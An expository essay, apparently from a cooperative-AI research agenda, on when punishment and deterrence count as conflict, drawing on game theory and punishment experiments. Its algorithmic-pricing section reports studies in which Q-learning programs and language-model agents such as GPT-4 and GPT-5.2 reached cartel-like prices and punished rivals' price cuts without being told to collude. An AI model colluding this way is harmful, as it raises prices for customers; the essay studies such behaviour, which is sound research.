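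A fallback can be very harmful and still be an improvement. In an example from the agenda, A demands a 50% share of the values that a future AI system will have. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands are incompatible, so under the original programs B sets off the device. The new programs make the same demands, but if bargaining fails, both sides try to take over without using doomsday devices. Many people would still call that struggle a serious conflict.

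The new programs help only if agents want to use them. An agent may worry that being willing to renegotiate will make the other side bargain harder. One of DiGiovanni and colleagues' central assumptions is that players are certain this won't happen. If two programs don't end up renegotiating, players are certain that the counterpart responds to the program that was willing to renegotiate exactly as it would have responded to the original. Agents might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

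Making conflict less harmful can also encourage agents to take more risks. A driver with good insurance may drive less carefully, and an agent that expects a simulated war instead of a real one may make higher demands. The agenda discusses two requirements that would rule this out. "Participation independence" requires an agent to make the same demands as it would have if the other side hadn't joined the arrangement. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to make the same demands as if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. An agent might demand 60% whether or not the other side joins, but it might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't. It would then meet the first requirement but not the second. The agenda leaves open whether the second is necessary.

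This risk is especially important for enforcement, because the threat has to keep deterring defection. In the token example, A's developers lose nothing real if B destroys the tokens. If they decide in advance whether their agent will defect, they have no reason to fear B's threat and may tell the agent to defect. The threat deters defection only if an agent that really cares about the tokens makes the decision. The agenda makes a similar point about timing, that an agent with something at stake sets the demands only if the surrogate goal comes first.

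The Center expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from ever changing its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda proposes testing whether AI models endorse commitments that would prevent these improvements, and studying when agents will agree to them. The Center's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the concepts involved, even with a lot of context.

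### What it costs to keep a threat ready

Maintaining the threat took few resources in the earlier example of deterrence. But it keeps taking resources for as long as the threat lasts, so the total can eventually exceed what would be lost in a fight.

Coe (2012) argues in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that this is a neglected cause of war. If peace costs the two sides more than war would, no peaceful division of what remains can give both as much as they expect from fighting. In the earlier example with $100 at stake, war costs each side $20 and is worth $30 to each on average. Suppose each side has to spend $3 a year on arms in peacetime, indefinitely, and δ is 0.9 from one year to the next. Each side's discounted spending then totals $30, which leaves only $40 of the $100 to divide, too little to give both sides $30. If a war would end the need to arm, both would prefer it to armed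 peace.

Coe argues that the Iraq War, which began in 2003, arose in this way from the costs of maintaining the balance of power between the United States and Iraq. He also points out that costly peace raises the same puzzle as war, because both sides would do better to disarm together. He answers that the usual causes of war, private information and the inability to make binding commitments, can also cause costly peace. Whether the sides fight then depends on whether war or peace is less costly.

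Arming can also make a threat harder to maintain. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Spending on arms to deter an attack makes the status quo less valuable to a state, so it has less to lose by attacking. The other state then needs more arms to deter it, which makes the status quo less valuable to that other state as well.

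Any estimate of avoidable harm therefore has to include the losses the alternatives would cause. If A and B could reduce false alarms from 5% to 1% while still catching every defection, and they punished with two rounds of mutual defection, each would get 2.96 a round instead of 2.83, a gain of 0.13. If the better monitoring took 0.2 a round from each of them to run, they would do better to accept the false alarms and the punishments that follow.

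### Counting only the excess

These examples suggest a compromise between counting all harm from enforcement as conflict and counting none of it. Under a least-harm criterion, harm is conflict only to the extent that it exceeds what is needed to enforce cooperation. When players sometimes make mistakes, most of the harm from grim trigger would then be conflict, because a short punishment would deter defection just as well. The small loss that remains under the mildest effective punishment would not count as conflict, because it is needed to sustain cooperation.

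This criterion fits our intuitions about excessive force, and we can apply it without knowing what the punisher wants. A selfish player who keeps playing grim trigger out of habit does as much unnecessary harm as a vengeful one. The criterion also handles deterrence better than simply counting losses. If a threat fails and both sides suffer, the loss counts as conflict only if a milder threat, or one less harmful to the side making it, would have protected the victim just as well.

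Its weakness is that "what enforcement needs" depends on what we assume the players can do and know. In the false-alarm example, the least harmful punishment changes with each assumption, even though the payoffs, the players' patience and the error rate stay the same.

| What the players can do or see | Least harmful response considered here | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| See that an alarm went off | Both defect for two rounds | 2.83 |
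| Also see the same die roll | Both defect for one round, and one time in five for a second | 2.89 |
| See which player the alarm accuses | The accused cooperates for a round while the other defects | 2.98 |

Two rounds of mutual defection are therefore necessary under the first set of assumptions and excessive under the other two. An observer who forgets that the players can't tell who defected will mistake necessary harm for needless harm, and one who underestimates what the players can see will make the opposite mistake.

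The same problem arises with a single act of retaliation. In the earlier deterrence example, an attacker gains 4 from an attack, but retaliation makes the attacker lose 20 and the victim lose 5. If the attacker were certain to face retaliation, a loss of only 5 would be enough to deter the attack. If the victim's loss from retaliating also fell in proportion, to 1.25, an attack that went ahead anyway would destroy a total of 12.25 instead of 31. By this standard, most of the damage from the harsher retaliation is unnecessary.

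But the attacker may doubt that the victim will retaliate at all. The harsher threat works if the attacker thinks retaliation is more than 20% likely, while the milder one requires more than 80%. The harm the victim needs to threaten therefore depends on the attacker's beliefs, which the victim may have to guess. If the threat is too mild, the attacker strikes, but a threat harsher than needed means that any retaliation does unnecessary damage.

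We could judge the victim by what it had good reason to believe when it made the threat. That would be fairer to the victim, but two identical retaliations could then count differently because one victim knew more about its attacker. We could instead judge by the facts, but we might then count as conflict some harm that nobody at the time could have known was unnecessary. The least-harm criterion doesn't settle which standard to use.

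## What the harm enforces, and who bears the cost

Under the least-harm criterion, harm doesn't count as conflict if an arrangement couldn't last without it. That makes sense only if the arrangement is worth keeping, but punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, including behaviour that hurts everyone who takes part.

Suppose ten villagers have a rule that each must throw away 2 units every round. If someone refuses, the villager whose turn it is must give up 1 unit to take 4 from the refuser. A villager who skips this duty loses 4 in the next round in the same way, and so does anyone who then fails to punish the skipper. Refusing saves 2 and loses 4. Skipping the duty saves 1 and loses 4 a round later, which isn't worthwhile if the discount factor δ is above 1/4. All ten therefore throw away 2 units every round, and nobody has to punish anyone.

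Now suppose each villager instead has to spend 2 on a shared well, and each villager's contribution gives each of the other nine a benefit of 1. Every villager now gains 7 a round instead of losing 2. But refusing still saves 2 and loses 4, so the threat works just as before.

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modelled how behaviour evolves to explain why people punish at all, since those who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) report one of the model's findings, that punishment that leaves the punisher better off may spread at first but can't become very common. Punishing those who fail to punish removes this limit, but it works for any rule, including rules that don't benefit the group.

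The avoidable-loss definition works fairly well for the wasteful rule. All ten villagers would be better off without the rule, so it counts as conflict, although an odd kind in which nobody fights. But if nine villagers each have to give their 2 units to the tenth instead, nothing is wasted. The tenth villager gets 18 units a round and would lose them if the rule ended, so the same threats no longer count as conflict under this definition.

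### Fighting to keep a monopoly

Harm that builds a reputation can also protect an arrangement that benefits only the punisher. In the standard example, the chain-store game that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978, a chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, each knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If one enters, the store can share the market or start a ruinous price war.

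| What happens in a town | Store | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The competitor enters and the store shares | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

Fighting lowers the store's payoff from 2 to 0, but each competitor who later stays out raises it from 2 to 5, so deterring one competitor more than makes up for one fight. If the store had to fight the first three competitors and the other 17 then stayed away, it would get 85 in total, compared with 40 from sharing in every town.

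This plan fails in the last town. With no later competitors to frighten, the store will share, and the twentieth competitor enters because it knows this. That competitor will enter even if the store fights in the nineteenth town, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first, so everyone enters and the store never fights. Selten found deterrence more plausible, but Trockel (1986) points out that the formal analysis of Selten's game doesn't support it.

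Kreps and Wilson (1982) and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), two later treatments that Trockel lists, restored deterrence by making competitors slightly unsure how the store will behave. Suppose competitors think there is a 1% chance that the store is a committed fighter, which fights whatever the loss. A competitor gets 1 by staying out, 2 by entering if the store doesn't fight, and 0 by entering if it does, so it stays out if it thinks a fight is more than 50% likely. In the last town, only a committed fighter would fight, so the competitor there stays out only if it thinks the store is at least 50% likely to be one.

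In the second-to-last town, an ordinary store may fight to look committed. Let p be the competitors' estimate of the chance that the store is a committed fighter. In equilibrium, an ordinary store fights just often enough that a fight would raise this estimate to 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the estimate after a fight is p divided by the total chance of a fight, so that total chance must be 2p. The competitor in this town stays out if 2p is above 1/2, so p only has to be above 1/4. Each additional remaining town halves the threshold, so with n towns left it is (1/2)ⁿ.

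With seven towns left, the threshold is 1/128, or about 0.8%. A 1% suspicion exceeds it, so the first 14 competitors stay out. An ordinary store gets 5 in each of the first 14 towns and can expect an average of 2 in each of the last six, for a total of 82 instead of 40.

The store never has to fight in the first 14 towns, so there is no costly harm to classify in those towns. There is also no avoidable loss, at least by the Pareto test, because the store prefers its monopoly to sharing. The monopoly is better by the total-welfare test too, since 5 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. But these payoffs leave out the customers. If sharing the market lowered prices enough to save the customers in each town 3, the total would be 7 with sharing and 6 with the monopoly.

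### When firms cooperate and customers pay

The running example looks quite different if A and B are firms, cooperating means charging a high price, defecting means undercutting, and the firms' customers have payoffs too.

| | A | B | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge a high price | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A undercuts B | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Both charge a low price | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

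If only the firms count, low prices are an avoidable loss of 2 for each of them, so competition is conflict and a cartel isn't. If the customers count as a third party, no outcome is better for all three than low prices, so competition isn't conflict. But the cartel isn't conflict under the Pareto test either, because lowering prices would hurt at least one firm. Only the total-welfare test classifies the cartel as conflict, because it reduces total welfare by 4 a round.

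In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple pricing programs could learn to enforce such a cartel without instructions. The programs competed in a simulated market using Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each price will earn in the long run, given the most recent prices. They could communicate only through their prices. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

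Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to find more profitable prices. Economists use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments. By that standard, whether the programs are colluding depends largely on whether the price cuts that follow a deviation deter it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of pricing programs and doubt that the programs keep prices high by punishing price cuts. The programs charged an average of about 1.78 for something that cost 1 to produce, compared with 1.47 under competition. In 92% of pairs, a one-round price cut lost money once the rival had reacted, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a firm that planned its best sequence of prices against the rival's fixed strategy would have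 earned 17.5% more on average. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival also cut its price after the other firm raised its own. When the researchers matched programs from different pairs, most of the gap between their prices and the competitive price disappeared.

Their explanation is that training leaves each pair with a habit of returning to its high prices after almost any disturbance. The programs have stopped experimenting by the end of training, so they never discover the profitable ways to undercut. The 17.5% figure may overstate the gap, since it fell to 10.4% in five pairs that trained for as long as Calvano and colleagues' programs did. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, is more inclined to call the result collusion, and reports that learned punishments made one-round deviations unprofitable in 36% of simulations. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider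 one-round deviations too easy a test.

### The newest results with language models

Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning programs, because they don't need to learn the market from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, and the instructions didn't mention collusion. Prices rose well above the competitive level, and with one version of the instructions, profits came close to those of a monopoly.

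The agents sometimes wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. The agents' prices also tended to follow their rivals' earlier prices, as we would expect if they were punishing price cuts.

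Following a rival's price isn't very strong evidence of punishment, though. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that a firm interested only in this round's profit would also respond to a rival's price cut, with a cut roughly 30% to 45% as large. They therefore copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared the rival's next move with its move in the original. Of the nine prompted pricing agents they tested, only GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, punished the cut, matching it in full. Up to 16% of the responses from open-weight agents mentioned price wars or retaliation, but those agents never retaliated.

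Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't clearly above the competitive level. In the August 2026 version of their study, Fish and colleagues report that their results still hold with GPT-5.2. The difference may be partly because Tran and Yu's sessions were at most half as long. In two of them, prices were still falling at round 100.

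Tran and Yu also trained a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model against two kinds of scripted rival. One copied the model's last price, and the model learned to keep its price high to avoid being undercut in turn. The other kept cheating, and the model learned to match its cuts. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both pairings charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The copies trained against the price-copying rival didn't respond to a 10% price cut, so cheating would have been profitable. The copies trained against the cheating rival matched the cut and cheating lost money, but only in four of nine training runs.

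Customers would pay the same to either pair, but only the second pair enforces its prices. Even in that pair, training rewarded the model for profiting against a cheat rather than for keeping a cartel together, so it is hard to tell what the model's price cuts are for. Their purpose matters under the motive definition, but not under a definition based on the loss to customers.

How firms use a language model also affects what their customers pay. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied firms that sell identical goods, so the cheaper one takes all the sales. Models that saw the full price history and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Models that saw only summaries, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards competitive pricing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*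 (2026) reports that differences between the agents usually weaken collusion, but a large model and a small one can reinforce it, with the large model setting the price and the small one following.

A milder punishment can be worse for customers. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an algorithm that answers a price cut with one round at the competitive price and then returns to the collusive price. This is far better than grim trigger by the least-harm criterion, but it keeps the cartel going after a false alarm that would have ended a grim-trigger cartel.

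### Extortion

In those markets, the punishment protects an arrangement that both firms like. A player can also use punishment to impose terms that suit only itself. Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that one player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can fix how the players share any gains from cooperation. Suppose A chooses its move at random, with probabilities that depend only on the last round, and never pays the fee.

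| Last round | Chance that A cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| A cooperated and B defected | 1/2 |
| A defected and B cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

With these probabilities, A's long-run average exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as B's does, whatever B does. If B always defects, both average 1. If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, which gives B an average of about 1.91 and A about 3.73. B can't get a higher average than this.

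A's defections respond to what B does and give B a reason to cooperate, so they enforce cooperation in the same sense as grim trigger does. The result is also efficient, because any change that helped B would hurt A. Under the avoidable-loss definition, A and B are not in conflict while B submits. If B defects to demand better terms, both payoffs drop to 1 and the conflict begins, apparently through B's choice.

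Holding out may still be sensible for B. When B holds out, A loses 2.73 a round and B only 0.91, so A has more reason than B to give way, if it can change its strategy. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, with B as the responder. If both players use A's strategy, each insists on three times the other's gain. That is possible only if neither gains anything, so both get 1.

### When both sides think they are enforcing fairness

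The extortioner wants more than an equal share of the payoff in a symmetric game. Many real disputes have no division that everyone recognises as equal, and each side may sincerely believe the other is cheating.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) defines a norm as a set of acceptable strategies, a test for whether someone has departed from them, and a punishment for doing so. An agent can choose among norms with a welfare function, which ranks outcomes by the payoffs of everyone involved. One such function adds the payoffs together, another multiplies them, and a third uses only the lowest.

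Some outcomes fail under any reasonable function of this kind. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game that can end in payoffs of (15, 10) or (1, 11). The second player prefers (1, 11). But an impartial function has to treat (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), which gives both players less than (15, 10). Anyone who punishes to get (1, 11) therefore can't appeal to an impartial standard.

Other disagreements are harder to settle. Suppose two delivery companies, A and B, each get 0 on any day they use different depots. Sharing the north depot gives A 8 and B 3, while sharing the south depot gives A 5 and B 4. A insists on the north depot because the total is higher, and B insists on the south because the worse-off company gets more. Each treats the other's choice as a violation and gives up 1 to reduce the other's payoff by 4. Both end up with −5 a day, although sharing either depot would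 be far better for both.

Each company is punishing what it takes to be unfair behaviour in order to stop it, and neither wants the other's loss for its own sake. Under the motive definition, both are therefore enforcing cooperation, even though no cooperation takes place. Under the avoidable-loss definition, they are in conflict, which is the more natural answer.

Stastny and colleagues observed this kind of mistake in a simple computer game where two agents collect coins. Taking certain coins together always gives the highest total, but it benefits one agent more than the other. The other agent can make up some of the difference by collecting other coins alone. The researchers trained some agents to maximise the total and others to limit inequality as well. Each agent could punish defection. When agents with different standards met, they sometimes classified moves that served the other's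 standard as defection and punished them. Agents trained separately on the same standard did only slightly worse together than agents trained as a pair, but those with different standards did much worse.

Their remedy is to give each agent a list of acceptable standards. Before punishing another agent, an agent checks whether the other's behaviour fits a different standard on its own list. If it does, the agent chooses again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards. In a simpler game where two players must choose the same option, the players failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common.

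However, an agent with a longer list of acceptable outcomes is easier to exploit. If A accepts either depot and B accepts only the south one, they will always use the south depot. A developer who expects this has a reason to shorten the list, and if both developers do so, the agents go back to punishing each other. A flexible agent's losses are still limited, because its list needn't include any outcome as lopsided as (1, 11).

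### Whose welfare counts, and by which standard

An observer who wants to excuse only enforcement that supports good arrangements has to decide whose payoffs matter and how to compare them. In the chain-store game, these decisions can change whether the enforcement is excused. The table uses the assumption that a shared market saves customers 3.

| Whose payoffs count | Standard | Monopoly | Shared market | Better outcome |
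|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store and competitor | Total | 6 | 4 | Monopoly |
| Store and competitor | Lowest payoff | 1 | 2 | Shared market |
| Customers as well | Total | 6 | 7 | Shared market |
| Customers as well | Lowest payoff | 0 | 2 | Shared market |

One response is to keep the definition of conflict neutral about fairness. An observer can then record that the delivery companies are in conflict without deciding which depot they should use. If the definition excluded harm that enforces fair terms, both companies would claim that their own harm did so.

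A neutral use of "conflict" also lets us say that some conflicts are worth having. Refusing the extortioner's terms lowers both players' payoffs for as long as the refusal lasts, but B may still be right to refuse. Calling this cooperation because B's cause is just would hide those losses. Bichler and colleagues take a similar approach to pricing. They avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because of its legal connotations and report how far prices rise above the competitive level, which readers can accept whatever they think the law should be.

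Even a definition of conflict that is neutral about fairness favors the parties it counts. If a developer tested two pricing agents for conflict and counted only the agents' own payoffs, a stable cartel would score best. Training agents to avoid conflict could then teach them to collude.

A more limited definition could excuse enforcement unless it supports terms that no impartial standard would favour. This definition wouldn't excuse punishment that supports (1, 11), but it would leave the dispute over the depots open. It might also excuse extortion. Payoffs of 3 each have a higher total, minimum and product than the extortionate payoffs of 3.73 and 1.91, but an impartial standard based only on the highest payoff would favour the extortioner's terms.

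A fairness standard wouldn't help customers by itself. Two colluding firms that earn 3 each are treating each other impartially, so the standard can count against their cartel only if customers are among the parties it applies to.

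## What experiments with people show about costly punishment

The players in the earlier models punish only when their strategies call for it, but people are less predictable. In experiments they sometimes fine the wrong person, start feuds, or pay to punish someone who will never find out, so the ability to punish may or may not benefit their groups.

Many of the experiments use a public goods game, which is like a Prisoner's Dilemma for several players. In a common version, each of four players gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Each player then gets 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, so the group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor gets only 0.4. Each player earns 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. The players then see what the others contributed, and can give up 1 token to reduce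 another player's total by 3.

Such a fine destroys 4 tokens, and each extra token in the pot gains the group 0.6. For the group to break even, the fine must therefore lead to about 6.7 tokens of extra contributions, in that round or later ones.

In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter describe one of the best-known experiments on costly punishment, in which punishers had nothing material to gain. They report that cooperation flourished when players could punish and broke down when they couldn't, and they attribute the punishment to negative emotions towards defectors. But Engelmann and Nikiforakis list this experiment among several in which groups earned less when their members could punish.

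### How long the group stays together

Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). After 10 rounds, players who could punish had earned less on average than players who couldn't. Over 50 rounds they earned more. Reason reports that this was because they contributed enthusiastically once they knew free riding would bring a fine, and spending on fines fell to almost nothing. Gächter explains in Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that by then the threat of punishment was usually enough.

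The length of the game can reverse the result. Suppose punishment lowers each player's earnings by 3 tokens a round for the first eight rounds, and raises them by 2 a round after that. After 10 rounds, each player is 20 tokens worse off than without punishment. They break even after 20 rounds, and after 50 each is 60 tokens better off.

If the costly-harm definition counts later rounds, a fine in round 3 may be conflict in the short game but not in the long one. Someone who watched only the first ten rounds couldn't tell the two cases apart.

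Even in the long game, average earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth and last round. According to Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, some players tried free riding in that round and others punished with impunity. With no rounds left, later earnings could not make up for those fines.

More time may not always help, either. In the four-player game, everyone starts each round with 20 new tokens, regardless of any fines in the last one. But Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) point out that hunters who beat a lazy companion leave both him and themselves with less energy for the next day's hunt. A smaller catch then weakens everyone further. If players punish heavily at the start, as they usually do, these losses could wipe out the benefits of a long relationship. However, if hunters never punish, cooperation may collapse anyway.

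### When the target hits back

In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 participants from Boston-area colleges play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, so the target of a fine knew who had imposed it. After each round there was a 75% chance of another. In every round a player could cooperate, paying 1 to give the other player 2 (or 3 in a second version), or defect, gaining 1 while the other lost 1. Some players could also pay 1, the same fee as in the running example, to take 4 from the other.

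With the smaller benefit, people cooperated in 21.2% of their decisions when they couldn't punish and in 52.4% when they could. With the larger benefit, the figures were 43.0% and 59.7%. Average earnings didn't change significantly in either version, so the losses from punishment roughly cancelled the gains from cooperation.

The people who punished most tended to earn least. In the version with the smaller benefit, none of the five highest earners ever punished. Because the high earners might simply have met nicer partners, Dreber and colleagues also looked at how players responded to a defection. The difference was clearest there, with high earners usually defecting in return and low earners more likely to pay to fine the defector.

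The individual games show how punishment failed. In one, a player cooperated, saw the other defect, and then punished the other player four times in a row. The other player kept defecting, and the two finished with −10 and −9. In another, the player being fined began fining back. After six rounds they had −20 and −14, whereas cooperating throughout would have given them 6 each. Their combined total was 46 lower than it could have been, which counts as conflict under the avoidable-loss definition, whoever was in the right.

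Dreber and colleagues conclude that costly punishment escalates conflicts instead of moderating them, and suggest that people may have evolved to punish in order to dominate others. This is good evidence for treating punishment as conflict in short relationships between two people. (The average game would last only four rounds at those odds, and Dreber and colleagues accept that punishment might raise earnings in longer ones.)

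The finding is weaker evidence that punishment is useless, since the option to punish more than doubled cooperation in one version of the experiment. The high earners may have benefited from meeting people whom others had taught to fear a fine. If so, the punishers paid for cooperation that benefited others, although those others gained no more in total than the punishers and their targets lost.

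Players who expect retaliation may also decide not to punish. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, note this concern for groups that stay together, citing Nikiforakis's 2008 work on counter-punishment and the results of Dreber and colleagues. An experimenter who keeps punishers anonymous therefore removes one of the main dangers that enforcers face outside the laboratory.

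### Fining the people who contribute most

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the four-player game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Each group played ten rounds with fines and ten without, and players never learned who had fined them. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities. The last column converts the change in contributions into earnings, at 0.6 tokens per token contributed, before subtracting anything lost to fines.

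| City | Contribution without fines | Contribution with fines | Change in earnings before fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +5.2 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +3.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +4.1 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +5.5 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.4 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.4 |

Each fine destroys 4 tokens, so in Boston the option to punish left the group better off as long as players received fewer than 1.3 fines each per round. In Athens the option produced no gain to offset the fines, so every fine was a loss. The option to punish raised contributions at least somewhat in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

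Much of the difference came from what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, fining someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in some cities, but in others people fined these players as harshly as they fined free riders. People contributed much less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Free riders there also responded less to fines, perhaps because they could expect a fine even if they contributed more.

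Revenge explains part of this. People who had received more fines in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, even after Herrmann and colleagues accounted for how much everyone had contributed. The punishers couldn't know who had fined them, so they retaliated against high contributors, who were the most likely to have done it.

Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in those where people are more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that punishment benefits a group only if strong norms of cooperation accompany it. The evidence fits this, but consists of correlations across a small number of cities. People in the cities that later had the most antisocial punishment contributed less even in the first round, before anyone had been fined, so the fines may have resulted partly from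 low trust or low expectations.

It is also unclear how the motive definition should classify these fines. "Antisocial" describes who received the fine, and the punisher might have wanted revenge, a higher rank, or more contributions. If two players each contribute 12, one might fine the other out of spite, or in the hope that the other will contribute 20 next time, which would be enforcement. In most cities, people imposed smaller antisocial fines on players who had contributed more. Herrmann and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with an attempt to raise contributions.

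### The same fine in 360 settings

Each of these experiments fixes most features of the game, so it is hard to tell which features explain the different results. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds, the price of a fine and whether players could talk. The study tested 360 versions of the game, half with punishment and half without, on 7,100 people recruited online. *Science* has since published the work, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

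In Alsobay and colleagues' first wave of games, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players could give. But it lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what players earn when nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn when everyone contributes everything. In a second wave with new versions of the game, average earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68 with punishment, though this drop just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

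The averages combine very different results. In the second wave, punishment reduced earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. These extremes probably exaggerate the true range, because each comes from only 8 to 12 games per condition and the most extreme of 20 results are likely to be partly due to luck. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between versions account for about 37% of the variation in that wave.

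Communication was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. By chatting, players can agree on what everyone should contribute and who deserves a fine, which may prevent arbitrary fines and feuds. Longer games made punishment more useful only when players could communicate. This seems to limit the earlier finding about 50 rounds, but Alsobay and colleagues' games lasted at most 30, so they may have ended before punishment could produce a net benefit.

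Surprisingly, the ratio of a fine's cost to the damage it did hardly mattered for prediction, although in the models it determines whether a punishment is worth carrying out and whether it deters. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the social setting may matter more than the mechanics, but acknowledge that their statistical model may have missed a real effect.

They also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict earnings in each game with punishment, given its rules and the earnings without punishment. None of the 553 did better than the statistical model. The experts' average prediction was about as accurate as guessing the same typical value every time, and no better than the public's. This is a problem for the least-harm criterion, because to apply it we have to predict what would have happened with less punishment, and even people who study these games seem to be bad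 at that.

### Punishing someone who won't find out in time

If people punish to change how others behave, they should punish less when the target won't know about it. Fudenberg and Pathak tested this with 132 people from universities in the Boston area, using the four-player game with new groups every round. After each round, some players saw the fines they had received. The others saw only their total, and only after ten rounds.

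People punished no less when the fines were hidden. The share who punished in a given round was about 12 percentage points higher, and players contributed 60–65% of their tokens instead of 35–45%. The increase is doubtful, because only 44 people played with visible fines, and contributions in one of the four sessions with hidden fines were almost as low as with visible fines. But the results count against the idea that people punish mainly to get better treatment in later rounds, or to improve the target's behaviour towards the next group.

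Hidden fines were also large enough to deter free riding. A player who contributes 10 tokens less than the others gains only 6 before fines, because they also receive less from the pot. Fudenberg and Pathak estimate that this player would lose about 3 extra tokens to fines when fines were visible, and 6.6 when they were hidden. On average, free riding was therefore still profitable with visible fines, but not with hidden ones. Players couldn't learn this from their own losses during the ten rounds, so Fudenberg and Pathak suggest that players correctly expected others to punish free riders.

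This resembles the earlier case of vengeful players whose known temper keeps the peace. But players must have good reason to expect punishment. Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, found that the option to punish did not promote cooperation when a fine was unlikely to take effect and free riders often escaped.

Fudenberg and Pathak's players eventually saw their total fines, so a punisher could still have hoped to teach them something. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) removed this possibility in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*. In their game, a punisher and a bystander each start with 5 Swiss francs, which they can entrust to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiply whatever the trustee receives. The trustee then returns 0%, 25% or 50% to one of the two, while a computer decides how much the other gets back. The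 punisher then gets another 5 francs and can spend any of it to make the trustee lose twice as much.

In some games, the trustee received a letter about the punishment. In others, the trustee never found out, and couldn't work out the punishment from the final payment because the payment depended on several amounts the trustee didn't know. The punishers had to pass a quiz on this. In a third set of games, the computer made all the returns, so the trustee had done nothing wrong.

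These variations separate three motives. The table gives Crockett and colleagues' predictions about when a punisher with each motive would fine an unfair return more than a fair one.

| Motive | Trustee learns of the fine | Trustee never learns of it | Computer chose the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Wish to harm wrongdoers | Yes | Yes | No |
| General spite or dislike of inequality | Yes | Yes | Yes |

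The 111 punishers, all young men, spent more on fining unfair trustees even when the trustees would never know they had been fined. When a punisher got nothing back, the hidden fines were also larger if the trustee had chosen that outcome than if the computer had. General spite and dislike of inequality therefore can't explain all the hidden punishment, much of which looks like vengefulness.

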